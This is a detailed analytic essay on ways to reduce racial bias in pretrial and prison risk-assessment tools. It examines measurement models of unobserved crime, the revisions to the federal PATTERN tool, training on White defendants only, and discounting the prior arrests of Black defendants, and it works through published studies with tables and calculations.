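Dropping a predictor is a crude way to deal with a skew if one knows roughly how the skew arises. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, propose to keep the predictor and model the skew. They treat crime as a quantity that nobody observes and write down how it might produce the arrests that police record. In the simulated world of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, the two main relations are

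arrests = α × policing + γ × crime + noise,

crime = β × policing + noise.

A further term links a person's crime in one period to their crime in the next. The model estimates the amount of crime from the arrests, so two arrests can indicate less crime in a heavily policed area than elsewhere. It is Bayesian because it starts from stated assumptions about the likely size of α, β and γ and revises them using the data. It is hierarchical because the recorded arrests depend on unobserved crime, which in turn depends on other things.

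In the simulation, the method forecast crime more accurately than either ordinary model at every value of β, and it came close to a model trained on the true outcomes. Its errors were also uncorrelated with the level of policing. Both ordinary models, including the one that left out neighbourhood, made errors that varied systematically by neighbourhood. Removing a predictor can therefore improve the forecasts overall and still leave them skewed against some areas.

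The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Mikhaeil and colleagues gave the model starting assumptions centred on the true values of β and γ. Arrest data alone cannot reveal these values, but they knew them because they had generated the data. When they supplied wrong values, accuracy fell. An error in β, the link between policing and crime, was especially likely to bring back the skew by neighbourhood. They accept that the true crime rate cannot be known and that any forecast of crime from arrests depends on untestable assumptions.

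The method needs a reliable estimate of how many cases go unrecorded, which is available in the other example, diabetes. In the United States, about 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Researchers know this because surveys have measured people's blood sugar. With those figures built in, the model forecast diabetes better than ordinary models did, whether or not the ordinary models included insurance status. No survey measures crime as reliably as blood tests measure diabetes.

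Deciding whether to leave out a predictor also requires knowledge of how policing relates to crime, but less than a measurement model does. To drop a predictor safely, a developer only has to know that its link with crime is weak enough, while a measurement model needs a fairly good estimate of how strong the link is. Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest running the model with a range of values for this strength to see how much the forecasts change. If a defendant is high risk under some plausible values and low risk under others, the arrest records are not enough to determine the risk, and a court is better off knowing that than receiving a single score.

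### What happened when federal prisons removed items

Officials in Berk and Elzarka's city had dropped zip codes from an earlier tool. A better-documented case is PATTERN, which federal prisons have used since the First Step Act of 2018 to rate prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release. According to *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, those rated medium or high have to petition the warden before the credits count.

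The first version of the tool appeared in July 2019. After public comment, the Justice Department removed two items that, according to the National Institute of Justice, people believed to "exacerbate racial disparities". One was age at first arrest or conviction. The other was voluntary surrender, which means reporting to prison instead of being taken there. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) reports that removing them reduced predictive accuracy by about one percent, which both the Department and its independent review committee found acceptable.

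Age at first arrest depends on policing, since a teenager in a heavily policed area is likely to be arrested sooner. Berk and Elzarka kept a similar input, age at first adult charge, and their model relied on it more than on any other. PATTERN probably lost so little accuracy when age at first arrest was removed because it still uses the person's current age and a criminal history score, which carry much of the same information. That overlap also limits how much the removal could improve fairness.

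The Department gave these AUCs by race, before and after the revision, for the scales that forecast any re-arrest or return to federal prison.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Black men | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| White women | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Black women | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The revision also added items, such as time without a disciplinary infraction, so the table does not isolate the effect of the two removals. Nearly equal AUCs across groups do not show that a tool is neutral, although the Department had called the original tool neutral for that reason. An AUC for Black men compares Black men only with one another. Adding ten points to every Black man's score would leave that AUC unchanged but send far more Black men into the higher risk categories.

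Critics also wanted the Department of Justice to stop counting violations of supervised release, the period of monitoring after prison, because they believed officials were quicker to send Black and Hispanic people back to prison. The Department reported that removing these violations would widen the racial disparity and make the tool less accurate. Among people released between 2009 and 2015, 7.9% of White, 7.3% of Black and 7.5% of Hispanic people had a violation and no other recidivism.

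Including an item that is about equally common in every group can narrow the difference in scores, even if officials have a lot of discretion over it, because the scores then depend less on items that differ. The Department's percentages are weaker evidence that officials treat people alike, because they leave out anyone who also had a new arrest and don't show how often people in each group broke the rules. Still, the episode suggests that an item's reputation alone is not enough reason to exclude it.

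Removing the two items did not end the disparities. Johnson (2022) reported for NPR that the tool still treated people of different races differently after several rounds of changes. According to Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022), relative to White prisoners, the tool overpredicted recidivism for some groups but underpredicted it by 12% to 15% for Native American men, and it underpredicted violent recidivism by 4% to 5% for Black men. Dropping an item from every scale is unlikely to correct both kinds of error. Route Fifty recommends trying the methods that Skeem and Lowenkamp tested.

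The Department then prepared another version, partly to correct mistakes that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. Officials said it would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues" (Connecticut Public, 2022). The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79 for this version, PATTERN 1.3. A later Office of Justice Programs review found that the general scales still overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women relative to White people.

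These reviews measure overprediction against later arrests, so the general scales overstate even Black prisoners' risk of arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the scales overstate their risk of committing crime by even more. Removing predictors does not address the ACLU's objection that PATTERN forecasts arrest or a return to prison, and that arrest measures policing more reliably than it measures crime.

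PATTERN 1.3 took effect in May 2022, and GAO described it as the most recent version in January 2026. It has 15 items, including a criminal history score and a history of violence. Any new arrest within three years, except for most traffic offences, still counts as recidivism. The Department had planned to publish its yearly checks of the tool in an annual report to Congress, but the legal requirement to produce that report expired in 2025.

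## Training the model only on the privileged group

Under this remedy, developers train the model only on the most privileged group, here White defendants, and then use it to forecast for everybody. Because the training data include no Black defendants, the model forecasts their risk as if they were White. Berk and Elzarka meant the remedy as a reply to critics who say that White people are privileged in the courts.

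Training the model only on White defendants can hurt Black defendants as well as help them. It tends to lower their risk scores if Black people are re-arrested more often than White people with the same record, and to raise those scores if Black people are re-arrested less often.

### What white-training removes and what it leaves

Re-arrest rates can differ between two groups because people in one group have longer records, or because people with the same record have different chances of a new arrest. Write x for a record, f_W(x) for the risk of re-arrest among White defendants with that record, and f_B(x) for the risk among Black defendants with it. Let M be the average of f_W(x) over the records of Black defendants. M is the rate that Black defendants would have if each of their records carried the White risk. Then

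Black rate − White rate = (M − White rate) + (Black rate − M).

The difference M − White rate comes entirely from differences between the two groups' records. The difference Black rate − M comes entirely from the gap between f_B(x) and f_W(x), the rates for Black and white defendants with the same record. A model trained only on white defendants estimates f_W and applies it to everyone, so its average forecast for Black defendants is M, which includes the first difference but not the second.

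The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a split of this kind in 1955 to compare rates between populations. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each used one to study pay. They asked, in effect, what women would earn if employers rewarded their qualifications as they reward men's. Berk and Elzarka note that their own remedy is related to this method.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose the same remedy under the name "minorities-as-whites". Their example has 50 Black and 50 White defendants, and the outcome is failure to appear in court. 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the White defendants have a criminal history. Their figures imply the following rates.

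| | No criminal history | Criminal history | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants who fail to appear | 0% | 67% | 20% |
| Black defendants who fail to appear | 50% | 88% | 80% |
| White-trained forecast for Black defendants | 0% | 67% | 53% |

The groups differ by 60 percentage points. Of these, 33 come from the difference in their records (53 − 20) and 27 from the difference in what those records mean (80 − 53). Training the model only on white defendants removes the 27 points, which favours Black defendants in this example.

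The split does not show whether either part is fair. Women may have fewer qualifications because schools discriminated against them, and Black defendants may have longer records because police watched them more closely. A model trained only on white defendants still carries that kind of unfairness into its predictions.

### What happened in the trial

Berk and Elzarka trained their model on White defendants, then tested it separately on White and Black defendants it had not seen.

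| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 60,524 | 120,466 |
| Forecast: no arrest | 59% | 54% |
| Forecast: non-violent arrest | 32% | 30% |
| Forecast: violent arrest | 9% | 16% |
| Prediction error, no-arrest forecasts | 30% | 33% |
| Prediction error, non-violent forecasts | 51% | 57% |
| Prediction error, violent forecasts | 82% | 80% |

The prediction errors were fairly close. Berk and Elzarka report that the differences kept the same direction when they changed the model's settings, and that the differences shown are on the high side. The forecasts of violence differed much more. Among people with no new arrest of any kind, the model had forecast violence for 7% of White defendants and 12% of Black defendants. Berk and Elzarka expected some stakeholders to object, and concluded that white-training was not enough by itself.

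Their counts also allow a rough version of Kitagawa's split. Among people the model forecast as having no arrest, 5% of White and 8% of Black defendants later had a violent re-arrest. Among those it forecast as having a non-violent arrest, the figures were 8% and 12%, and among those it forecast as violent, 18% and 20%. At the White rate for each forecast, about 8% of Black defendants would have had a violent re-arrest. The actual figures were 11.3% for Black defendants and 7.3% for White defendants. The different mix of forecasts therefore accounts for less than one percentage point of the four-point gap.

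This suggests that Black defendants in this city had a higher chance of violent re-arrest than white defendants with the same record, so training on white defendants probably gave Black defendants lower forecasts than training on Black defendants would have. But three forecast categories are a rough substitute for 21 predictors, and Black defendants may have had more serious records within each category. The extra re-arrests could also reflect policing, not only conduct.

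### Whether the remaining gap must come from the data

Berk and Elzarka conclude from the trial that "whatever the bias, it cannot be blamed on the algorithm." They argue that because the model treats everyone as White, any remaining unfairness must come from the data. They hope this will move the debate from technical complaints to substantive ones, such as over-policing and inflated arrest records.

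If a fixed formula produces different results for two groups, the groups' records must differ. This is true of any tool that does not use race, including an ordinary model trained on both groups, so training only on white people's records adds nothing to the argument.

The size of the gap also depends on which differences in the records the formula counts. Berk and Elzarka's white-trained model relied mainly on age at first adult charge, the number of property priors and current age. A model that relied on other predictors could produce a wider or narrower gap from the same records. The cost ratio also affects the gap, and is probably the main reason the gap in violent forecasts was 13 points in Berk and Kuchibhotla's white-trained model instead of 7. Officials choose that ratio, and they could not derive it from even perfect arrest records.

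White-training can also introduce error. If f_W misjudges Black defendants because their records mean something different from White defendants' records, the decision to train on White defendants caused the error, even if the records are completely accurate.

### Three arrests in New Orleans

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson gives an example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", so three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city. They hardly ever arrested White men, so a White man with three arrests was probably unusually prone to trouble. Mayson uses the example to argue against race-blind tools, which rate the two men as equally risky, but it is an even better argument against white-training.

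Suppose that 50% of White men with three arrests go on to have a new arrest, compared with 30% of Black men with three arrests, and that there are two Black men for every White man in this group. A pooled model that ignores race will assign them all the average risk, 37%. A white-trained model will assign them all 50%. The table also shows the results with the two risks swapped.

| | Three arrests signal less risk for Black men | Three arrests signal more risk for Black men |
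|---|---|---|
| Risk among White men | 50% | 30% |
| Risk among Black men | 30% | 50% |
| Pooled model's score for both | 37% | 43% |
| White-trained model's score for both | 50% | 30% |
| Change in a Black man's score | +13 points | −13 points |

In the New Orleans case, the tool treats a man whom police stopped for trivial reasons like the rare White man who drew police attention even though police were paying little attention to White men. A remedy meant to correct for over-policing would then do the most harm to the people police had arrested most readily.

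Some evidence suggests that this also happens outside New Orleans. Mayson cites separate findings by Richard Berk and by the tool developer Marie VanNostrand and colleagues that past misdemeanour convictions predicted serious re-arrest less well for people of colour than for White people. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission replaced past arrests with convictions in its proposed tool because the predictive value of arrests differed so much by race, although this made the tool less accurate.

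Berk and Elzarka's results for violent re-arrest seem to show the opposite, so the direction probably varies with the place, the predictor and the outcome. A developer can find the direction by fitting f_W and f_B separately and comparing them on the records of Black defendants. Berk and Elzarka do not report this comparison.

### The claim that nobody loses

Berk and Elzarka write that with white-training "no group is made worse off" and at least one group gains. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. They contrast white-training with affirmative action in college admissions, where some White applicants lose a place they would otherwise have had. The claim that no group is made worse off depends on several premises, any of which could fail.

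Whether Black defendants get lower scores than before depends on what records predict in each group, as the New Orleans example shows. Even if the average Black score falls, some people's scores may rise. A model trained only on white defendants might give less weight to drug charges and more to property charges, which would lower one Black defendant's score and raise another's. Berk and Elzarka discuss only groups, and they did not compare each person's forecasts under the two models.

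Another premise is that White defendants' scores stay the same. That holds if courts already judge White defendants by a White-only model, but if white-training replaces a pooled model, their scores change too. In the New Orleans calculation, the White man's score also rises from 37% to 50%, which may be more accurate but leaves him worse off.

The claim also assumes that courts do not ration release. With a fixed cut-off, one person's lower score does not reduce other defendants' chances of release. But if a jail has limited beds and the court releases people in order of risk, lowest first, anyone who moves up the list pushes someone else down. Release then works like college admission, even though the argument depends on a contrast between the two.

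The trial does not support the claim. The pooled baseline, which is doubtful, forecast violence for 12% of each group. Training only on White defendants changed this to 9% of White defendants and 16% of Black defendants, which, taken at face value, would mean that it helped the first group and hurt the second. That comparison is too unreliable to prove harm, but the study has no better one that could prove a benefit. The claim also covers only effects on defendants, not on anyone a released person might injure.

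### When white-training can work

If records meant the same thing in both groups, f_W and f_B would be identical, and a pooled model would learn the same formula from more cases. Berk and Elzarka suggest that the practices behind recidivism may be very similar for the two groups, since their results for White defendants hardly changed when they trained the model on White defendants alone. If the practices are that similar, training only on White defendants had little to correct.

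White-training is useful when f_W and f_B differ because of unequal policing after release. Suppose earlier arrests reflect conduct equally well in both groups, but police watch Black defendants more closely after release. Black defendants will then have more re-arrests than White defendants with the same record and the same later conduct. A model trained only on White defendants leaves this extra risk of arrest out of its predictions. Yang and Dobbie similarly argue for using White defendants as the standard because re-arrests may measure White defendants' conduct more objectively.

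Usually, though, the policing that skews later arrests has also skewed the earlier arrests used to predict them. Suppose police make an arrest for 1 in 10 offences by White people and 2 in 10 by Black people, and that everyone offends at a steady rate. If a White man and a Black man each commit 20 offences over five years, the White man is arrested twice and the Black man four times, and the same happens over the next five years. Because later arrests equal earlier ones in both groups, white-training produces the same formula as pooled training. It forecasts two arrests for the White man and four for the Black man, although they have behaved identically.

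Treating a Black man as if he were White would require changing his record as well as the formula. Yang and Dobbie accept that criminal records may overstate Black people's offending, and say they know of no systematic way to correct for this.

Training only on White defendants also requires enough White cases that resemble each Black case. Among the released defendants in Yang and Dobbie's New York data, Black men had on average 1.9 earlier failures to appear and 0.59 felony convictions, compared with 0.9 and 0.22 for White men. Restricting training to White defendants discarded three quarters of the cases, including most of those with long records. In Berk and Elzarka's study, the White training data probably contained only a few thousand people with a violent re-arrest, since the White test data contained 4,415.

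The model has to extrapolate when a defendant's record is unlike those of the White defendants it was trained on. A decision tree gives the same answer for every value beyond its last cutoff, so someone with 150 priors may get the same score as someone with 60. Berk and Elzarka found that the estimated risk of violence fell for people with more than 100 property priors, a range where the model had very few cases to learn from. They do not report how many Black defendants had records with no close White match.

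White and Black defendants must also be included in the data by similar criteria. Both studies cover only people whom a court released, and a magistrate may have seen warning signs that the data omit. Suppose half the people with a given record show such a sign and have a 40% risk, while the rest have a 20% risk. The true average is 30% in both groups. If magistrates release all the White defendants but only the Black defendants without the sign, the data will show a risk of 30% for White people and 20% for Black people.

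A pooled model would give everyone with that record a score between the two figures. A model trained only on White defendants would give everyone 30%, which is correct for the whole group but worse for Black defendants than the pooled score. If magistrates had instead been stricter with White defendants, the score from the White-only model would be too low.

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth studied this kind of selection in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (2020). In their basic model, the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting algorithm favours that group, because only its safest-looking members get into the data. They call this bias reversal. An algorithm can instead inherit the bias, depending on how the decision-maker affects the data and which outcome the developers choose. Where reversal occurs, training only on white defendants can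 cancel an advantage that Black defendants would have had under a model trained on all defendants.

### Separate models and neutralized race

A developer who believes that the same record means different things for Black and White defendants could train a separate model on each group and use it only for that group. Three arrests in New Orleans would then count for less against a Black man than against a White man. Berk did something like this with young offenders to give both groups the same cost ratio, and according to Mayson the result was a different algorithm for each group.

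Separate models keep both parts of Kitagawa's split, so they usually predict re-arrest more accurately, but they also learn any extra risk that comes from heavier policing. Yang and Dobbie expect them to widen the racial gap in most cases where Black defendants have the higher recorded risk. Two people with identical records can get different scores because of their race, which creates legal difficulties.

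Yang and Dobbie's other proposal includes race when fitting the model, then enters the same average value of race for everyone when making forecasts. In their example of 100 defendants, a model that ignores race adds 71 percentage points to the predicted risk of anyone with a criminal history. Including race reduces this to 54 points, because criminal history no longer serves partly as a proxy for being Black. The forecasts use the 54-point figure, and two people with the same record get the same score regardless of race.

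The method with neutralized race, which Yang and Dobbie call "colorblinding inputs", assumes in its simplest form that a criminal history adds the same amount of risk in both groups. White-training instead uses the amount it adds for White people, which is 67 points in the example. As a result, the first method gives average forecasts of 37% for White and 64% for Black defendants, while white-training gives 20% and 53%. White-training produces lower scores for both groups but a wider gap between them.

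Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which courts had released Black or White men before trial. The outcome was again failure to appear, the only risk New York judges could lawfully consider when setting bail. Some predictors had quite different weights in the White-only model, so the same record did not indicate the same risk in both groups. Being ten years older lowered the risk by 1.2 points in that model, compared with 2.6 points in the combined model, which was fitted to everyone with race included. A property charge raised the risk by 2.6 points in the White-only model but lowered it by 1.3 points in the combined model.

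The published weights and averages allow an estimate of M for New York. The White-only weights give a risk of about 12% for the average Black defendant's record. The actual rates were 10% for White defendants and 16% for Black defendants, so about a third of the gap came from differences in the measured records. Training only on White defendants removes the other two thirds from the forecasts.

It had far less effect on who would go free. Yang and Dobbie simulated a court that releases a fixed share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk, and calculated the percentage of those released who were Black. Black men made up 76% of the sample.

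| Share of defendants released | Race included | Race left out | Race neutralized | White-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |

Most of the improvement came from simply leaving race out. Training only on White defendants added another 0.8 points when the court released half the defendants, but did very slightly worse than leaving race out when it released 70% (71.75% against 71.83%). The effect is small because a court that releases a fixed share of defendants needs only the order of their scores. Leaving race out had already removed most of the racial difference in what a place in that order means, and lowering everybody's score doesn't change the order. Because the simulation had only two groups, each additional Black defendant released also meant one fewer White defendant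 released, so the claim that nobody loses is false here.

Training only on white defendants made more difference when the outcome was a new arrest than when it was failure to appear in court. In a February 2020 draft by Yang and Dobbie, it raised the Black share of those released from 66.0% to 68.0% at a release rate of 50%, while neutralizing race raised it to 66.8%. This would be expected if policing affects re-arrest more than court attendance, but a real difference in offending could produce the same result.

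Neither method reduced accuracy much. At a release rate of 50%, 8.38% of those released failed to appear when the model left out race, compared with 8.40% when it neutralized race and 8.42% with white-training. At a release rate of 90%, white-training raised the failure-to-appear rate more, from 12.61% to 12.90%.

### Checking the tool on the people it judges

White-training deliberately uses a tool built only on data from white people to assess people of other races, and prisoners have challenged similar practices in court. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man in a Canadian federal prison, objected to five psychological and risk assessment tools because researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners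 accurate. The service had known of the concern for years but kept using the tools without checking whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The Court did not find that the tools were invalid, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

The ruling implies that someone should check whether a tool works for the group it is used on, but not that the tool must be trained on that group. Berk and Elzarka tested their model on more than 120,000 Black defendants, and a forecast of violence was about as reliable for them as for White defendants. But they could check the forecasts only against re-arrests. If those records are too skewed to train on, they are also a poor test of whether the white-trained model is right about Black defendants, and if they are sound, there is little reason to exclude Black defendants from the training data. A better check would need evidence that depends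 less on police decisions, such as victims' reports or surveys in which people describe their own offending.

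## Discounting the prior arrests of the less privileged group

Training a model only on White defendants changes how a given record affects the forecast, but it doesn't correct a record that heavy policing has lengthened. In Berk and Elzarka's third remedy, developers reduce a Black defendant's counts of priors before the trained model scores that person, and leave White defendants' counts as recorded. If f is the trained model, x a person's counts of priors, z the other predictors and d the discount, a White defendant's forecast is f(x, z) and a Black defendant's is f(d(x), z).

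The remedy depends on the choice of d. Berk and Elzarka had no theory or policy to guide that choice, only the thought that some critics might say Black defendants' prior arrest counts were too high by a factor of two or more. None of the discounts they tried made the forecasts fairer, and the one in their main trial made Black defendants look more dangerous.

### Three discounts and their results

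In the main trial, the researchers replaced each person's count of prior arrests for serious crimes with its square root, to reduce the highest counts the most. They also tried halving the counts.

| Recorded priors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

The next table compares the white-trained model's forecasts for Black defendants with and without the square roots, using the counts in the study's confusion tables.

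| | Recorded priors | Square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: no arrest | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Forecast: non-violent arrest | 30.5% | 25.6% |
| Forecast: violent arrest | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| Prediction error, no-arrest forecasts | 33% | 35% |
| Prediction error, non-violent forecasts | 57% | 61% |
| Prediction error, violent forecasts | 80% | 84% |
| People with no new arrest whom the model forecast as violent | 12% | 17% |

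The share of Black defendants forecast as violent rose from 16% to 21%, while the share of White defendants stayed at 9%. Forecasts of violence increased by about 6,500, but correct ones increased by only 367, or 6% of the increase. Forecasting violence for Black defendants picked at random would have been correct about 11% of the time.

One figure in the study conflicts with this, but it seems to be a misprint. According to the table for the square-root trial, the model misclassified 30% of people with no new arrest, which would be an improvement on 36%. The counts in the same row give a rate of 39%.

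Some of the rise could be noise, because Berk and Elzarka may have drawn a new random split of the data. Discounting priors cannot change who has a new arrest, but the two tables contain different numbers of Black defendants (120,466 and 121,466) and of violent re-arrests (13,571 and 13,414).

Berk and Elzarka report only in a footnote to the October 2019 draft that halving the arrest counts changed almost nothing. In a second trial, they halved the counts and then changed any resulting count of one to zero, which made many Black defendants look like first offenders. The forecasts changed much as they had with square roots, so the rise is less likely to have been only noise. Berk and Elzarka published no tables for either trial.

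Berk and Elzarka suggest that unfairness in risk tools "may not derive from biases in prior record", though they call their transformations "hardly definitive". The trials are weak evidence of this, because a badly chosen discount can fail whether or not the records are inflated. The higher prediction errors add little support, because the study measured them against re-arrests, which heavier policing may also inflate. The rise in violent forecasts is stronger evidence, because the discount was meant to lower them.

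### How shrinking a record can raise the forecast

Berk and Elzarka's explanation is that the model learned from raw counts of prior arrests but then received their square roots. Its performance would suffer unless boosting had happened to find something close to a square root, which they think very unlikely. They had expected halving the counts to have little effect because it is a linear change.

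This is only partly convincing. If developers halve everyone's counts before training, the cut-offs in the decision trees halve too and the forecasts stay the same. Taking square roots before training also leaves the forecasts largely unchanged. But if developers halve the counts only at forecast time, a man with eight priors drops to four and falls below a cut-off of five, so a linear discount can also change the forecasts. The mismatch between training and forecasting explains why accuracy would fall, but not why the errors would tend to be false forecasts of violence.

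One hypothesis is that a long record of property crime mainly predicts another non-violent arrest. Discounting that record can then lower the score for non-violent arrest more than the score for violence. Because the model forecasts the outcome with the highest score, violence can become the forecast even though its own score has fallen. The scores below are invented.

| | No arrest | Non-violent arrest | Violent arrest | Forecast |
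|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 3 | 5 | 4 | Non-violent |
| Discounted record | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | Violent |

This hypothesis fits the trial, where the non-violent share fell by about as much as the violent share rose and the no-arrest share hardly changed. It must also fit the study's finding that estimated risk of violence rises between zero and 25 property priors. Shrinking those priors should therefore lower the score for violence, so the hypothesis works only if the score for non-violent arrest falls further. Berk and Elzarka don't show how estimated risk of non-violent arrest changes with property priors.

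Another possible explanation is that the altered records are unlike any in the training data. The discount reduced the priors but apparently not the number of earlier sentences, and it did not change the age at first adult charge. A man of 30 with six earlier sentences and a first adult charge at 18 might now have no serious priors on his record. Few White defendants in the training data would have had such a record, so the model had little basis for scoring it. Berk and colleagues' later method, which transforms all the predictors jointly, is less likely to produce such combinations. This hypothesis explains erratic forecasts better than it explains a consistent shift towards violence.

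Berk and Elzarka did not test either idea. They could have discounted one kind of prior at a time and counted the people whose forecasts changed. A simpler tool that only adds points for priors would avoid the problem, because a smaller count could never raise the score.

### How large a discount could be justified

Suppose again that police arrest Black people for 2 in 10 offences and White people for 1 in 10. A Black defendant's prior arrests should usually count for more than half as much as a White defendant's, even though the arrest rate is double, because a record also depends on luck.

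The calculation needs an assumption about how much offending varies from person to person. Rolph, Chaiken and Houchens (1981), in *Methods for Estimating Crime Rates of Individuals*, a report for the RAND Corporation, set out a simple model as a starting point. Each person commits crimes at random times but at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). The rates differ between people according to a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities that two numbers describe, its shape α and its rate β. The average person commits α/β offences in the period. If each offence leads to arrest with probability p, their formula becomes

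expected offences = (α + arrests) / (β + p).

If the shape is 2 and the rate is 0.5, the average person commits four offences. For someone with three arrests, the formula gives 5/0.6 = 8.3 offences when p is 0.1, and 5/0.7 = 7.1 when p is 0.2. Doubling the policing lowers the estimate by 14% rather than halving it.

A White man with three arrests is more likely to have committed about eight offences and been unlucky than to have committed the 30 that dividing three by p would give, because hardly anybody commits 30 if the average is four. Allowing for luck pulls both his estimate and the other group's estimate of 15 towards the average, and therefore towards each other.

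The 14% applies to the estimate of offending, while the white-trained model needs a number of arrests. The right number is the one that would imply 7.1 offences for a White man, which is 2.3. So the Black defendant's three arrests should go in as 2.3, a cut of 24%. In general,

d(arrests) = r × (α + arrests) − α, where r = (β + p for White people) / (β + p for Black people).

With the same figures, the formula turns one arrest into 0.6, ten into 8.3 and 100 into 85, so the proportional cut is largest for short records. Square roots do the reverse, leaving one arrest unchanged and cutting 100 to 10. They were therefore unsuitable for this purpose, and the model had not been trained on them. For a Black defendant with no arrests, the formula gives a number slightly below zero. Someone with no arrests despite being closely watched has probably offended less than a White person with the same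 record, and a proportional discount can't account for this because it leaves zero unchanged.

The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Rolph and colleagues fitted gamma distributions to Michigan prisoners' reports of their own crimes. The table shows the result for someone with three arrests in a year under two of those fits and under two invented distributions that each average four offences.

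| Assumed distribution | Shape | Rate | Offences if p = 0.1 | Offences if p = 0.2 | Cut in estimated offending | Three arrests become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People nearly alike (invented) | 20 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2% | 2.6 |
| The example above (invented) | 2 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 14% | 2.3 |
| Robbery of persons | 0.60 | 0.078 | 20.2 | 12.9 | 36% | 1.7 |
| Drug dealing | 0.22 | 0.00034 | 32.1 | 16.1 | 50% | 1.4 |

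If people offend at similar rates, three arrests are mostly bad luck, and the level of policing hardly affects the estimate of a person's offending. If a few people commit hundreds of offences and most commit hardly any, three arrests probably indicate a frequent offender, and it is right to cut the estimate by close to half. The cut is also larger for a longer record, because luck evens out over time. If the distribution in the worked example describes offences per year, a record covering 20 years raises the cut from 14% to 44%.

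The prisoners' answers suggest that offending is very uneven, which supports a discount larger than 14%. But prisoners are not typical of everyone who comes before a magistrate, and even among prisoners the distribution is uncertain. The reported robberies of persons also fitted a Pareto distribution, which has more people at the extreme and would make the discount about 50% instead of 36%. No standard curve fitted every crime, and Rolph and colleagues found that people commit some types in spurts, so three arrests might come from a single spree. So even a developer who knew that police arrest Black people twice as readily would not know how much to discount their prior arrests.

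### Arrests for violence may need no discount

The calculation so far assumes that police arrest Black offenders more readily than White offenders, but some evidence on violent crime goes against this. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examines about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police recorded in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Within states, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and White offenders, while arrest rates for robbery and assault were generally higher for White offenders.

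Lower arrest rates in places with larger shares of Black offenders largely explained that pattern. Police may put fewer resources into less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or residents who have long been over-policed may be less willing to help the police. The data omit unreported crimes, and the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes were analyzed, so this is not firm evidence that White offenders' records, rather than Black offenders', are inflated. Still, if White robbers do face a higher chance of arrest, the formula above would discount White defendants' prior robbery arrests.

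This counts against how Berk and Elzarka applied the remedy. They had already dropped the minor arrests, for which the evidence of unequal policing is strongest, so they mostly discounted prior arrests for serious crimes.

### Estimating the crimes that police miss

A better discount would start from an estimate of how often each kind of crime leads to arrest. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated these rates in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* and used them to test four risk scales. Two are from the Public Safety Assessment, one for any new arrest and one for a new violent arrest. The others are the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) and OGRS3, a British scale.

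They took 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, and matched Black and White people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The average gap in scores was small. Developers often rely on this kind of check. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), developers declare many tools objective because people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction.

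Zilka and colleagues then repeated the comparison with people matched on estimated crimes instead of arrests:

1. They estimated the chance of arrest for each offence, by race, sex and age. For drug offences and driving under the influence, they used a national survey that asks people about their own conduct. For property crime, assault, robbery and sexual offences, they used a national survey of victims.
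2. They divided each group's arrests by its chance of arrest to get its total number of offences. For example, 200 arrests at a 4% chance of arrest imply 5,000 offences, while 200 arrests at 8% imply 2,500.
3. They multiplied that total by λ, the share committed by people with an arrest record, and subtracted the arrests. If λ is one half, the two groups in the example have 2,300 and 1,050 unrecorded offences.
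4. They distributed those offences at random within each group, giving people with more arrests for that type of offence a higher chance of receiving one. A number called ω sets how much higher.

The gaps below are in percentage points of each scale's range, with Black people scoring higher in every case.

| Scale | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
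| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Zilka and colleagues report that the gap rises from between 0.5 and 2.8 points to between 4.5 and 11.0. It grows because Black people in the simulation have more arrests for the same amount of crime, and the scales use only what is in the records. The gap is still moderate in practice, since 7.1 points on the 1-to-6 scale for any new arrest is about a third of one step.

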